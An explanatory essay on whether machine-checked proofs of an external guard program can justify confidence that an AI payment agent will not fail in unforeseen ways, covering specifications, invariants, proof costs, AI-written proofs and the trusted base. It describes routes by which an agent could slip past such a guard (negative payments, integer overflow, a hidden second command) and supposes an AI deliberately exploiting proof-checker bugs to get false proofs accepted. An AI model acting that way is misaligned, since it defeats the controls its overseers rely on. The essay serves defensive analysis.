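# Can verified safety code justify confidence that an advanced AI will not fail in unforeseen ways?

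## The proposal and the argument behind it

Safety code is software meant to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. It consists of rules about what the AI may do, limits on how much it may do, and checks that stop a harmful action before it takes effect. One long-standing proposal for making an advanced AI safe rests almost entirely on such code. Engineers write a very large set of rules and safeguards, prove mathematically that the code enforces them, test the result, and then rely on it. The proposal is attractive because a proof covers cases that testers would never try, and a long enough list of rules seems to leave little out. It is less clear how much confidence the result would justify, especially against failures that nobody foresaw.

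Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. The agent reads invoices, pays suppliers and sends email in the company's name, and 10,000 written rules govern what it does. One rule forbids any payment above $500 unless a manager has confirmed it. Others restrict payments to an approved list of suppliers, forbid paying the same invoice twice, and keep customers' bank details out of outgoing email. Whenever the agent tries to pay or send something, a separate program, the guard, checks the action against the rules and allows or blocks it. The company has a machine-checked proof that the guard enforces all 10,000 rules, and its engineers have also tested the guard extensively.

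Only the number of rules in this example is unrealistic. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports in *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* that companies can already get corporate cards that let AI agents pay vendors and book travel, subject to spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. It also warns, in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), that giving one AI access to email, purchasing and payments can undo decades of financial controls at once. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a small guard with machine-checked proofs. Its 45 rules cover 43 tools for customer-service agents and take up 583 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. The imaginary company has more than 200 times as many rules.

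### Where the idea comes from

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) gave fictional robots three laws in order of priority. A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first two. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, sees these short, fixed laws as the pattern for a present-day gatekeeper's rulebook, then proves that no checkable rulebook can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones. Asimov based his plots on cases that the laws didn't settle. In "Runaround", as Robohub recounts, the robot Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a spot where gas endangers it. When it retreats, the danger fades and it turns back to obey the order, so it goes round in circles until its human keepers trigger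 the first law by putting their own lives at risk.

Half a century later two computer scientists treated the first law as an engineering problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a "softbot", or software robot, with instructions to bring disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up. To prevent this they defined two kinds of rule for a planning program:

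- A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition that no step of the plan may turn from true to false. For the softbot, the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If a planned deletion threatens that condition, the planner must archive the file first or give up the deletion, even when giving it up means refusing a human order.
- A *restore* rule is weaker. The agent may upset the condition while it works, as when it unpacks a compressed file to search it, but must try to put things back by the end. Where the order and the rule conflict, the order wins.

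No two dont-disturb rules can contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. The softbot therefore avoids a dilemma like Speedy's, at least among rules of this kind. But the scheme relies on strong assumptions that the agent knows the starting state of its world completely and correctly, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm. They ended with a list of open questions, the most important of which, they said, was how to relax the assumption of a static, fully known world.

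The idea of governing an AI by thousands of rules came up in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members take a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. A contributor started a thread titled *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*. The contributor wrote that many people believe rules like Asimov's would be enough to make such a machine safe, and asked where to find the arguments against this.

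The replies supplied some of those arguments, chiefly that a capable enough AI would find ways around any rules people gave it. They also made the proposal more definite than the opening post had. One commenter described an AI with "a thousand or ten thousand constraints", but only to object to it. Another wanted every AI to consult a single large database of law before acting, and granted that three to five laws were clearly too few but thought a few hundred thousand or a million might be enough. Someone also suggested building an AI that only writes proofs in a simple notation, sealing it off so that only a small proof-checking program reads its output, and using those proofs to establish that the code is correct.

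### Rules around the model

The thread's title describes rules inside the machine's own programming. Today's advanced AIs have no obvious place for such rules, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers train a large network on data, and the network learns its own ways of solving problems. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) said that, as a result, the company did not understand how its models do most of what they do. Computer Weekly quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict, even for their developers.

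A company can put its rules in the model's instructions and hope the model follows them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this in a simulated airline service desk. The agent had the airline's policy in its instructions, but 66.3% of its changes to bookings and other records broke the policy (36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation). With a rule-checking program between the agent and its tools, the rate on the stricter reading fell to 2.6%. The model was small by 2026 standards, so the 66.3% figure is little evidence of how the best models would behave, but it does show why a company might not want to leave enforcement to the model.

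Most safety code now takes the form of permissions, limits and checks outside the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, explains the reasoning in a post about its own product, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A language model only produces text, and another program has to turn that text into a payment or an email. A check at that point works regardless of what happens inside the model. AWS therefore advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted party. Its gateway blocks every action by default, and customers write rules that allow particular actions under particular conditions. Staff can write these rules in everyday English, which software converts into code. The service left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

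The guard that Sankar and colleagues built shows what such a check involves. Suppose the company's agent proposes to pay a supplier $800.

1. The guard intercepts the request and treats everything in it as unproven. If the agent adds that a manager has already agreed, that counts for nothing.
2. A connecting program looks up the relevant facts in the company's own records: whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether the invoice is still unpaid, and whether a manager has confirmed this payment to this supplier for this amount.
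3. The guard evaluates the rules. It allows the payment only if at least one rule permits payments of this type, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no fact that the rules depend on is missing or garbled.
4. If the answer is yes, the guard records the payment before sending it, so that the agent cannot make it a second time while the first is still in progress. If the answer is no, the agent can learn which rule it broke and try again properly.

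In simulated retail, airline and telecom work, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden actions by agents without the guard and none by agents with it. They counted violations using the same coded rules that the guard enforces, so the result is evidence that the guard enforces those rules, but not that they were the right rules.

When the rules are outside the model, a proof also needs to cover only the guard, an ordinary program that people wrote to be checked, rather than a vast network that its own makers cannot interpret. In principle, the proposal also applies to rules inside an AI, but all the working examples use external rules.

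### Specifications, proofs and tests

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. For the company's rule on large payments it might read, for every payment *p* that the agent could propose:

allowed(*p*) ⇒ amount(*p*) ≤ 500 or confirmed(*p*)

In words, if the guard allows a payment, then either the amount is at most $500 or a manager has confirmed it.

*Formal verification* means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Here the proof would establish that no combination of supplier, amount and invoice leads the guard to allow an unconfirmed payment above $500. *Testing* means running the program on chosen cases and looking at the results. An engineer might submit unconfirmed payments of $499, $500 and $501 to check that the guard blocks only the last. Correct results would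 be direct evidence about those three payments, but any conclusion about a payment of $70,000 would require a further inference.

Neither activity can show the company whether it wrote down the right rule. That requires *validation*, which means checking that the specification itself is what people need. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement in English that refunds are limited to $500 or less, but the code meant to enforce it allows a refund only if the amount is *less than* 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. If engineers took that line of code as their specification, they could prove a program correct against it without noticing the difference. Somebody has to compare the code with the English requirement, and then ask whether the requirement is what the business wanted.

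A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. Paying one invoice twice is a failure mode of the company's agent, and emailing a customer's bank details to a stranger is another. An *unforeseen failure* is a failure of a kind that the specification's writers did not think of, as opposed to one they considered and judged unlikely. Suppose they discussed the chance that a thief steals a manager's password and confirms a false payment, and they accepted the risk. If the theft happens, it is a kind of failure they had foreseen. Now suppose they wrote hundreds of rules about payments but never considered that an email can commit the company to a purchase. The agent emails a supplier to accept a new price for the next three years, which leaves the company owing a large sum even though no payment has reached the guard.

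### What confidence means here

Certainty would mean that error is impossible, and hardly anyone claims that for a complex system. *Justified confidence* is a matter of degree. A person has it when the evidence supports a belief about as strongly as the person holds it. Feeling sure is different, because the feeling can grow while the evidence stays the same. Commenters in the 2011 thread worried about this. One guessed that failsafes mostly create a false sense of security. Another, replying to the idea of a vast body of law for AIs, warned that with so many laws it becomes harder to think of something terrible that breaks none of them, and people may mistake that difficulty for safety. The managers of the imaginary company could make the same mistake. Nobody can keep 10,000 rules in mind, so a manager who fails to think of a gap has learned very little about whether there is one.

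One commenter in the thread proposed a better standard than 100% safety, arguing that people should ask whether a safeguard raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the probability of disaster, and by how much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has a 2% chance of ruining the company in a given year without the guard and a 0.1% chance with it. The guard guarantees nothing, but it is worth having because it cuts the risk to a twentieth. The commenter treated whether to switch the agent on at all as a separate question. The answer depends on the remaining risk and on what the company would lose by waiting, so the managers need some reason to believe the 0.1%.

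### The argument in five premises

Anyone who relies on the proposal is relying, openly or not, on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The proofs are sound and cover the code that runs.
2. The specification says what its authors meant.
3. It rules out every serious way of failing.
4. Its assumptions about the AI and the world hold in use.
5. The remaining doubt is small and can be estimated.

Therefore people are justified in being highly confident that the AI will not fail seriously, even in ways that nobody foresaw.

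For the company, the first premise means that the guard on its servers is the same program that the engineers proved correct, and that the proof contains no mistake. The second concerns errors like the $500 refund, where a rule exists but its code does something slightly different. The third concerns cases like the email that commits the company to a price, where the rules work exactly as intended but the loss still happens. The fourth would be false if someone had added a fraudulent supplier to the approved list, or if the agent could reach the bank without going through the guard.

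Sankar and colleagues state the guarantee for their own guard in a similar way. They prove that the guard allows an action only when the coded rules, under an independent mathematical definition of what those rules mean, allow it. To extend this result to what an agent can do, they also require that the connecting program report the facts accurately and that every action that matters pass through the guard. They note that the proofs would not catch errors or omissions made in turning the written policy into code.

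The first four premises are claims about the guard, its rules and its surroundings, while the fifth is about how well anyone knows that those claims are true. The company's managers might be right about all four without having good reason to think so. Their agent would then be safe, but their confidence in it would be correct only by luck.

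## What a proof about a program establishes

The argument's first premise is that the proofs are sound and cover the code that runs. To judge it, the company's managers need to know what their engineers have proved when they call the guard verified, and whether such a proof is practical for a program with 10,000 rules. A common objection to the whole proposal, and for a long time a good one, has been that real programs are too large to verify.

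### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A *precondition* is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a *postcondition* is one that must be true when it finishes. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a way of reasoning with the two that engineers still use. In today's notation,

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

means that if the precondition *P* is true and the code *C* runs to the end, the postcondition *Q* is true afterwards. For example, if an account holds at least $100 and the code subtracts $100, the account then holds at least $0.

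A guard handles one request after another, so its engineers also need a condition that stays true throughout. An *invariant* is a condition that no step of the program can turn from true to false. If engineers show that it is true at the start and that each kind of step preserves it, they know it is true after every step in a run of any length.

### A small guard, proved step by step

Suppose the company decides that its agent may spend at most $5,000 a day. The guard keeps a running figure called `total`, in cents, and sets it to 0 at midnight. Whenever the agent proposes a payment, the guard runs this code, in which `LIMIT` is 500,000 cents:

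```
pay(amount):
    if amount > 0 and amount <= LIMIT - total:
        total = total + amount
        send(amount)
    else:
        refuse
```

The specification is that the payments sent in a day never add up to more than `LIMIT`. To the computer, `total` is only a stored number, so the invariant needs one part that ties it to real payments and another that keeps it within bounds. Whenever the guard is waiting for a request:

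- `total` equals the sum of the payments sent so far that day, and
- 0 ≤ `total` ≤ `LIMIT`.

The proof takes four steps.

1. At midnight the guard has sent nothing and `total` is 0, so both parts are true.
2. Suppose both parts are true when a request arrives, and the guard refuses it. Nothing changes, so both are still true.
3. Suppose both parts are true when a request arrives, and the guard allows it. The guard sends `amount` and raises `total` by the same figure, so `total` still equals the sum sent. It allowed the payment only because `amount` ≤ `LIMIT` − `total`. Adding `total` to both sides gives `total` + `amount` ≤ `LIMIT`, and the left-hand side is the new `total`. Since `amount` is positive, the new `total` is not below 0 either.
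4. Every request ends in a refusal or a payment, so every request preserves the invariant. It is true at midnight, hence after the first request, hence after the second, and so on for any number of requests.

An engineer would write the same argument out in Lean or in a similar language, Rocq (formerly called Coq).

The programmer could have made it a precondition that `amount` is positive instead of checking this in the code. Steps 1 to 4 would still hold, but the caller, here the AI, would be responsible for meeting the condition. The AI could then propose a payment of −$1,000, which would lower `total` and allow an extra $1,000 in payments later in the day. When the caller is untrusted, the guard has to check such conditions itself. Even then, the proof relies on some preconditions, such as that no other program changes `total`.

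A small change to the code shows what a proof can catch. Suppose the programmer had written `total + amount <= LIMIT`, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, and in many of them a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If `total` is 400,000 and the agent proposes a payment of 2,147,483,647 cents, the computed sum is −2,147,083,649, which is well under the limit, so the guard sends $21,474,836.47. Tests with payments of $1, $1,000 and $6,000 would all have given the right answer, but an engineer attempting a proof with 32-bit arithmetic would get stuck at step 3, because the computed sum may differ from the true sum. If the proof instead assumed whole numbers of unlimited size, it would succeed and the flaw would remain. The original version is safe because `LIMIT` − `total` always lies between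 0 and `LIMIT`.

Testing every case is impractical, even for five lines of code. `total` has 500,001 possible values and `amount` has about 4.3 billion, which makes about 2.1 quadrillion combinations. The proof covers them all in four steps, while testing them at a million per second would take about 68 years.

The proof was short partly because the invariant was already stated. Finding the right invariant can be harder than writing the proof, as an experiment by Anthropic suggests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code behind 21 known bugs and had it look for them by attempting informal correctness proofs. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

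### What the property leaves out

The daily-limit proof covers every amount and every sequence of requests, but it establishes only that the guard never sends more than $5,000 in a calendar day. The proof would still be correct if the guard sent the whole $5,000 to a fraudster, paid the same invoice twice, or sent $5,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $5,000 two minutes later. A guard that refused every payment would also meet the specification. The engineers can exclude that case by also proving that the guard sends any positive amount that fits within what is left of the limit. Even together, the two proofs don't rule out paying a fraudster or paying an invoice twice.

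For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, urges people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties were verified. He argues that the phrase did less harm when verified programs took years to produce and specialists' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of such software perhaps a thousandfold, and a trivial property can now get a machine-checked proof as easily as an important one.

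The proof also assumes that the guard handles requests one at a time. Suppose the company runs two copies of the guard that share one `total`, which stands at $4,000, and two requests for $1,000 arrive together. Both copies read $4,000, both find that $1,000 fits, and the day's spending reaches $6,000. Engineers often look for faults like this by *model checking*. A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of the system, works through every state it can reach under every order of events, and prints the steps that lead to any violation. AWS has checked designs for its DynamoDB database with TLA+, a language for such descriptions, according to Thoughtworks' *Formal verification*. Model checking doesn't require anyone to find an invariant or write a proof, but the number of states multiplies with every part added. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion combinations.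 Engineers therefore tend to check small cases, such as two copies of the guard and three requests, whereas the deductive proof above holds for any limit and any number of requests.

### What proofs cost by hand

seL4 and CompCert became the standard examples of what verification can achieve and how much work it takes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced its proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert is a compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. The compiler and its proof together came to roughly 100,000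 lines of Rocq.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the effort at twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert. These must be person-years, since a team finished the seL4 proof within a few calendar years. The article also calls both programs practically bulletproof now, though Keles points out that people later found bugs in them.

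The 45 rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote average about 13 lines each, so the imaginary company's guard, with 10,000 similar rules, would need about 130,000 lines. At seL4's ratios, verifying it would have taken around 3 million lines of proof and 300 person-years of work. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because a rule about refunds is simpler than kernel code and some of the effort on seL4 went into reusable tools. But even a tenth of that work would have been too expensive for almost any business.

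### How AI has changed the cost

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a project with Theorem, a company building AI for program verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) said that program verification had until then taken years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most real projects. The two companies used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. These libraries are collections of ready-made code that other programs use for jobs such as decompressing files or decoding images.

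Each library's specification came from existing tests, so nobody had to invent one. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test sends its inputs through a particular entry point in the library. Claude turned "this should not crash on the inputs we try" into a mathematical statement about all inputs up to a certain size. It then wrote a proof in Rocq, whose kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs, checked it. If a bug prevented the proof, Claude could repair the code and prove the repaired version.

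EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of the 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and an assertion is a check in the code that stops the program when something has gone wrong. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

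All of this depends on a model of the computer. The proofs concern machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, and they describe mathematically how Linux responds to a program's requests. They also assume that the program has a fixed amount of memory, does one thing at a time (it is "single-threaded") and contains all the code it needs in a single file. Most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors, so running one of these libraries on them means running different instructions from the ones that Claude proved safe.

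The work also exposed bugs that fuzzing had missed for years, and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports hundreds of them. In one library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression, which might make the program write outside its allotted memory. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of working memory. Another depended on the order in which a program opened and closed files. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML documents, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Random inputs would seldom trigger faults like these, but anyone attempting a proof has to deal with every input that violates the property.

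Published accounts disagree about how long the proofs are. Smith (2026) titles his account *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles writes of a billion lines. The counts may differ because, for example, only one includes discarded attempts. Even the smaller figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof and comes to about 750,000 lines per entry point. No person could read that much or needs to, and the same is true of AI-written proofs in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 ran to roughly 17 million lines, and mathematicians rely on a kernel to check that such a proof has no gaps (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

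According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stressed that verified software can still contain errors, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in that particular proof. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. For the imaginary company, the important limit is the property itself. An image decoder that returns the wrong picture without crashing satisfies the property, and so would a guard that approved every payment.

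### Proofs about what a program is for

A project at Google DeepMind bears more directly on whether AI can also prove that a program does its particular job. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. The agents proved properties specific to Signal, including that messages sent before and after an attacker briefly takes over a phone stay protected.

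People and AI models wrote these specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents then wrote the proofs and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. The whole job took four weeks. Tom's Hardware divides the proof into 1.2 million lines about the cryptographic reasoning and 5.3 million lines showing that the compiled program matches it, whereas Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives only "over three million lines". To test whether the method could tell good code from bad, the researchers restored two previously fixed bugs in a copy of the code. Both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is evidence that the specifications were not trivial, since a trivial one would have let the bugs through.

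The proof covers much less than the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the program was a small test harness for one-to-one sessions and messaging, which leaves out part of Signal's code library. The Signal Foundation had also verified some pieces before the project began, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes. DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost.

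Still, 6.5 million lines in four weeks is twice the 3 million that the company's guard might need at seL4's ratio. DeepMind's proof concerned an Arm program, and other researchers have verified code for ordinary x86 machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* presents what Leip (2026) and his colleagues believe is the first published proof covering an x86 Linux program from start to finish. The choice of RISC-V in the Anthropic project therefore looks like a limit of that project, not of the technique.

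### How often AI succeeds

Finished projects are a poor guide to how often attempts succeed, because people are more likely to announce successes. Benchmarks also count failures, but their results go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), gave language models 12,504 specifications and asked for a program with a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs*, published at the start of 2024, presented nearly 66% as a notable result for a system that wrote proofs in the language Isabelle.

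A newer result suggests that the 27% for Lean is out of date. In February 2026 Theorem's *lf-lean* presented a translation of all 1,276 statements in a verification textbook from Rocq into Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. It took people about two days of work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Textbook material is easier than production software, but there is also some evidence from real systems. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a July 2025 proof, done by hand in four person-weeks, that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees when they are due. Category Labs' engineers would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof.

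A low success rate would matter less here than in most uses of AI. Yuriy Brun, senior author of the 2024 work, told Help Net Security that language models tend to "fail silently", presenting a wrong answer as if it were right. A proof checker removes most of that danger because it rejects a faulty proof however persuasive it looks. If the company's AI could prove only 27% of the rules, the engineers would know which 73% still needed work.

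### Keeping the proofs up to date

The company will have to redo its proof as its rules change. Suppose a manager cuts the daily limit from $5,000 to $3,000 at noon, when the agent has already spent $4,000. The invariant is now false, even though the guard worked correctly, because the proof assumed that `LIMIT` stays the same all day. The engineers have to decide what the rule should mean after such a change, restate the invariant and prove the code again. Until they finish, their proof is about a guard they no longer use. With 10,000 rules, a change like this might happen every day.

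A proof can also stop working when the program has not changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data in memory that Ochem, a product chief at AdaCore, which sells verification tools, had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the proving tool could no longer prove it, because such tools search for proofs using rules of thumb that change between versions. Ochem knew he could fix this by finding the checks that failed, giving the tool more time and adding hints where needed. He estimated that this would take several days of focused work and put it off for years, although he had more reason than most to keep his proofs working.

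He eventually gave the job to an AI agent. He found this effective because the code already contained much of the reasoning behind the proof, so the agent could see why the code was correct as well as what it was supposed to do. Anthropic's project also suggests that AI can do this work, since Claude wrote new proofs for the programs it had repaired. If such repairs become routine, the company could rerun every proof after each change and refuse to install any guard whose proof fails. Upkeep would then mean paying for computing and for an engineer's time on the cases the AI cannot fix.

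### How much of the size objection remains

"Too large to verify" is no longer a convincing objection for the company's guard. A 130,000-line program that only compares proposed actions with rules is the sort of software AI can now verify, and the price will probably keep falling. The objection is stronger for entire systems. UA.News reports that DeepMind itself thinks the method needs further development before it can be extended to large volumes of code and to all software.

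The projects that took the least human effort also had an existing source for their specifications, which the guard lacks. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from existing fuzz tests, and in the textbook translation, software generated them from the original text, so nobody had to decide what the programs were for. The Signal project had no such source, and experts reviewed every specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions.

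The company's share of that work is comparing each coded rule with what the company wants, which no proof checker can do for it. If someone who understands the business spends five minutes on each rule, 10,000 rules take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, which is feasible for the company.

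## What the proofs take on trust

A proof about a program treats many other things as correct without proving them. Together, these make up the *trusted base*. The argument's first premise depends on the trusted base as much as on the proofs, because a flawless proof about the guard is worth little if the compiler turns the guard into a different program.

For the company's guard, the trusted base has at least seven layers. The failures in this table are invented.

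| Layer | What the proof assumes | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a faulty proof that the guard enforces the daily limit |
| Translation into the proof language | The translated guard behaves like the original | The translated guard stops when a sum gets too large, but the real one carries on with a wrong number |
| Compiler | The machine instructions do what the source code says | A comparison goes wrong for negative numbers |
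| Runtime (support code that programs in a language rely on, for example to reserve memory) | It does its job correctly | It reserves too little memory, and the guard overwrites its own data |
| Operating system | It keeps other programs out of the guard's memory | Another program resets `total` to 0 |
| Hardware | It follows its manual | One flipped bit changes `total` from $4,000 to $1,378.56 |
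| Unproved code around the guard | It reports the facts accurately | It reads an old record and reports a paid invoice as unpaid |

The specification belongs to the trusted base too, but the argument treats it separately, as its second premise.

### Proof checkers

If the company's AI writes 3 million lines of proof that no person reads, trust in the proof depends heavily on the checker. The critical part of Lean's checker is a small kernel that every proof has to pass. Several people have also written independent kernels for Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops the language, encourages this because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

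In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that both Lean's own kernel and nanoda, an independent one, accepted it. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the proof exploited a separate bug in each kernel. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying that Kumar had used AI and that they pushed a fix an hour after learning of the Lean bug. Six days before releasing Lean 4.32.2, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

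These bugs are little reason to doubt a proof whose author was trying to prove something true. By Brossard's account, exploiting the July flaw took a deliberately malformed definition and an engineered collision between the codes that the kernel uses to identify expressions, which nobody is likely to produce by accident. But an AI might do it on purpose if its training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted and it found that fooling the checker was easier than proving the theorem. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", meaning bugs that let a kernel accept a false statement. The company can make this much harder by checking its finished proofs with several up-to-date kernels, each running separately from the AI's code, because a false proof would then have to get past all of them.

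An engineer can also enlarge the trusted base with a single command. Lean's `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so the proof relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this command to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string where the compiled code gave the whole text. This mismatch makes it possible to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list for this one included the reliance on the compiler, so engineers should read that list for each of their main theorems.

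### Compilers

Engineers usually prove things about source code, but the server runs the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing C compilers with a program called Csmith. Csmith writes a random C program that has exactly one correct meaning under the language standard. Several compilers translate the program, and all the translations should print the same number. If one prints a different number from the majority, its compiler probably has a bug.

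Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 teams of compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In one test, CompCert compiled a check of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The check should always return true, but the compiled program returned false. This can happen when a computer reads −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into 4,294,967,295.

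A similar mistake could let the agent break the daily limit despite the proof. If the compiler treated only the guard's comparison `amount > 0` as unsigned, a payment of −$1,000 would count as a large positive number and pass. It would also pass the second check, because −$1,000 is within the limit. The agent could then overspend by $1,000.

CompCert's wrong answer and five similar bugs came from its front end, the part, then unverified, that first processes the C code. Two more came from its mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced numbers that did not fit, but the next tool in the chain rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

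CompCert did much better in the middle part of the compiler, which rearranges programs to make them faster. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no bugs in that part of CompCert, though it found some in the same part of every other compiler tested. This is strong evidence for the proof, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find such bugs. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover some of the front-end conversions that had gone wrong.

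The company could avoid trusting the compiler by verifying the guard's machine instructions directly, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did in their projects. The proof would then depend on a mathematical description of the processor, which can have gaps like the one in CompCert's description of PowerPC.

### The code around the proved part

Other code has to receive the agent's request, look up the invoice and pass an approved payment to the bank. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well such code works in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems while losing, duplicating and reordering messages and interrupting writes to disk.

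The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools. In more than eight months of looking, they found none in the protocols, the procedures for keeping the copies consistent. A year of bug reports for four similar but unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, though those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, so the lack of protocol bugs after such a long search is some evidence that the proofs worked.

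Several of the bugs would be serious in a payment system. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a client's text contained one, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. If the company's connecting code had the same flaw, the agent could hide a second payment in the reference field of an approved one, and the code could send both to the bank. Chapar applied duplicated messages twice, which could replace a new value with an old one, so a paid invoice might become unpaid again. One bug even involved code generated from a proved function. The proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

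The worst tool bug could have made every proof meaningless. IronFleet's build tool reported success if the program that searched for proofs crashed, so it would have approved a program that asserted something false. The downloadable version of IronFleet contained incompatible files that caused this crash. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools deliberately false claims and checking that they reject them. The company could do this every day with very little effort.

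Errors in proved code are rare because proved code can fail in a way the proof was meant to exclude only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools contain another mistake that hides it. In unproved code, a single mistake is enough. IronFleet left the least code unproved of the three systems, and its shim layer had no known bugs.

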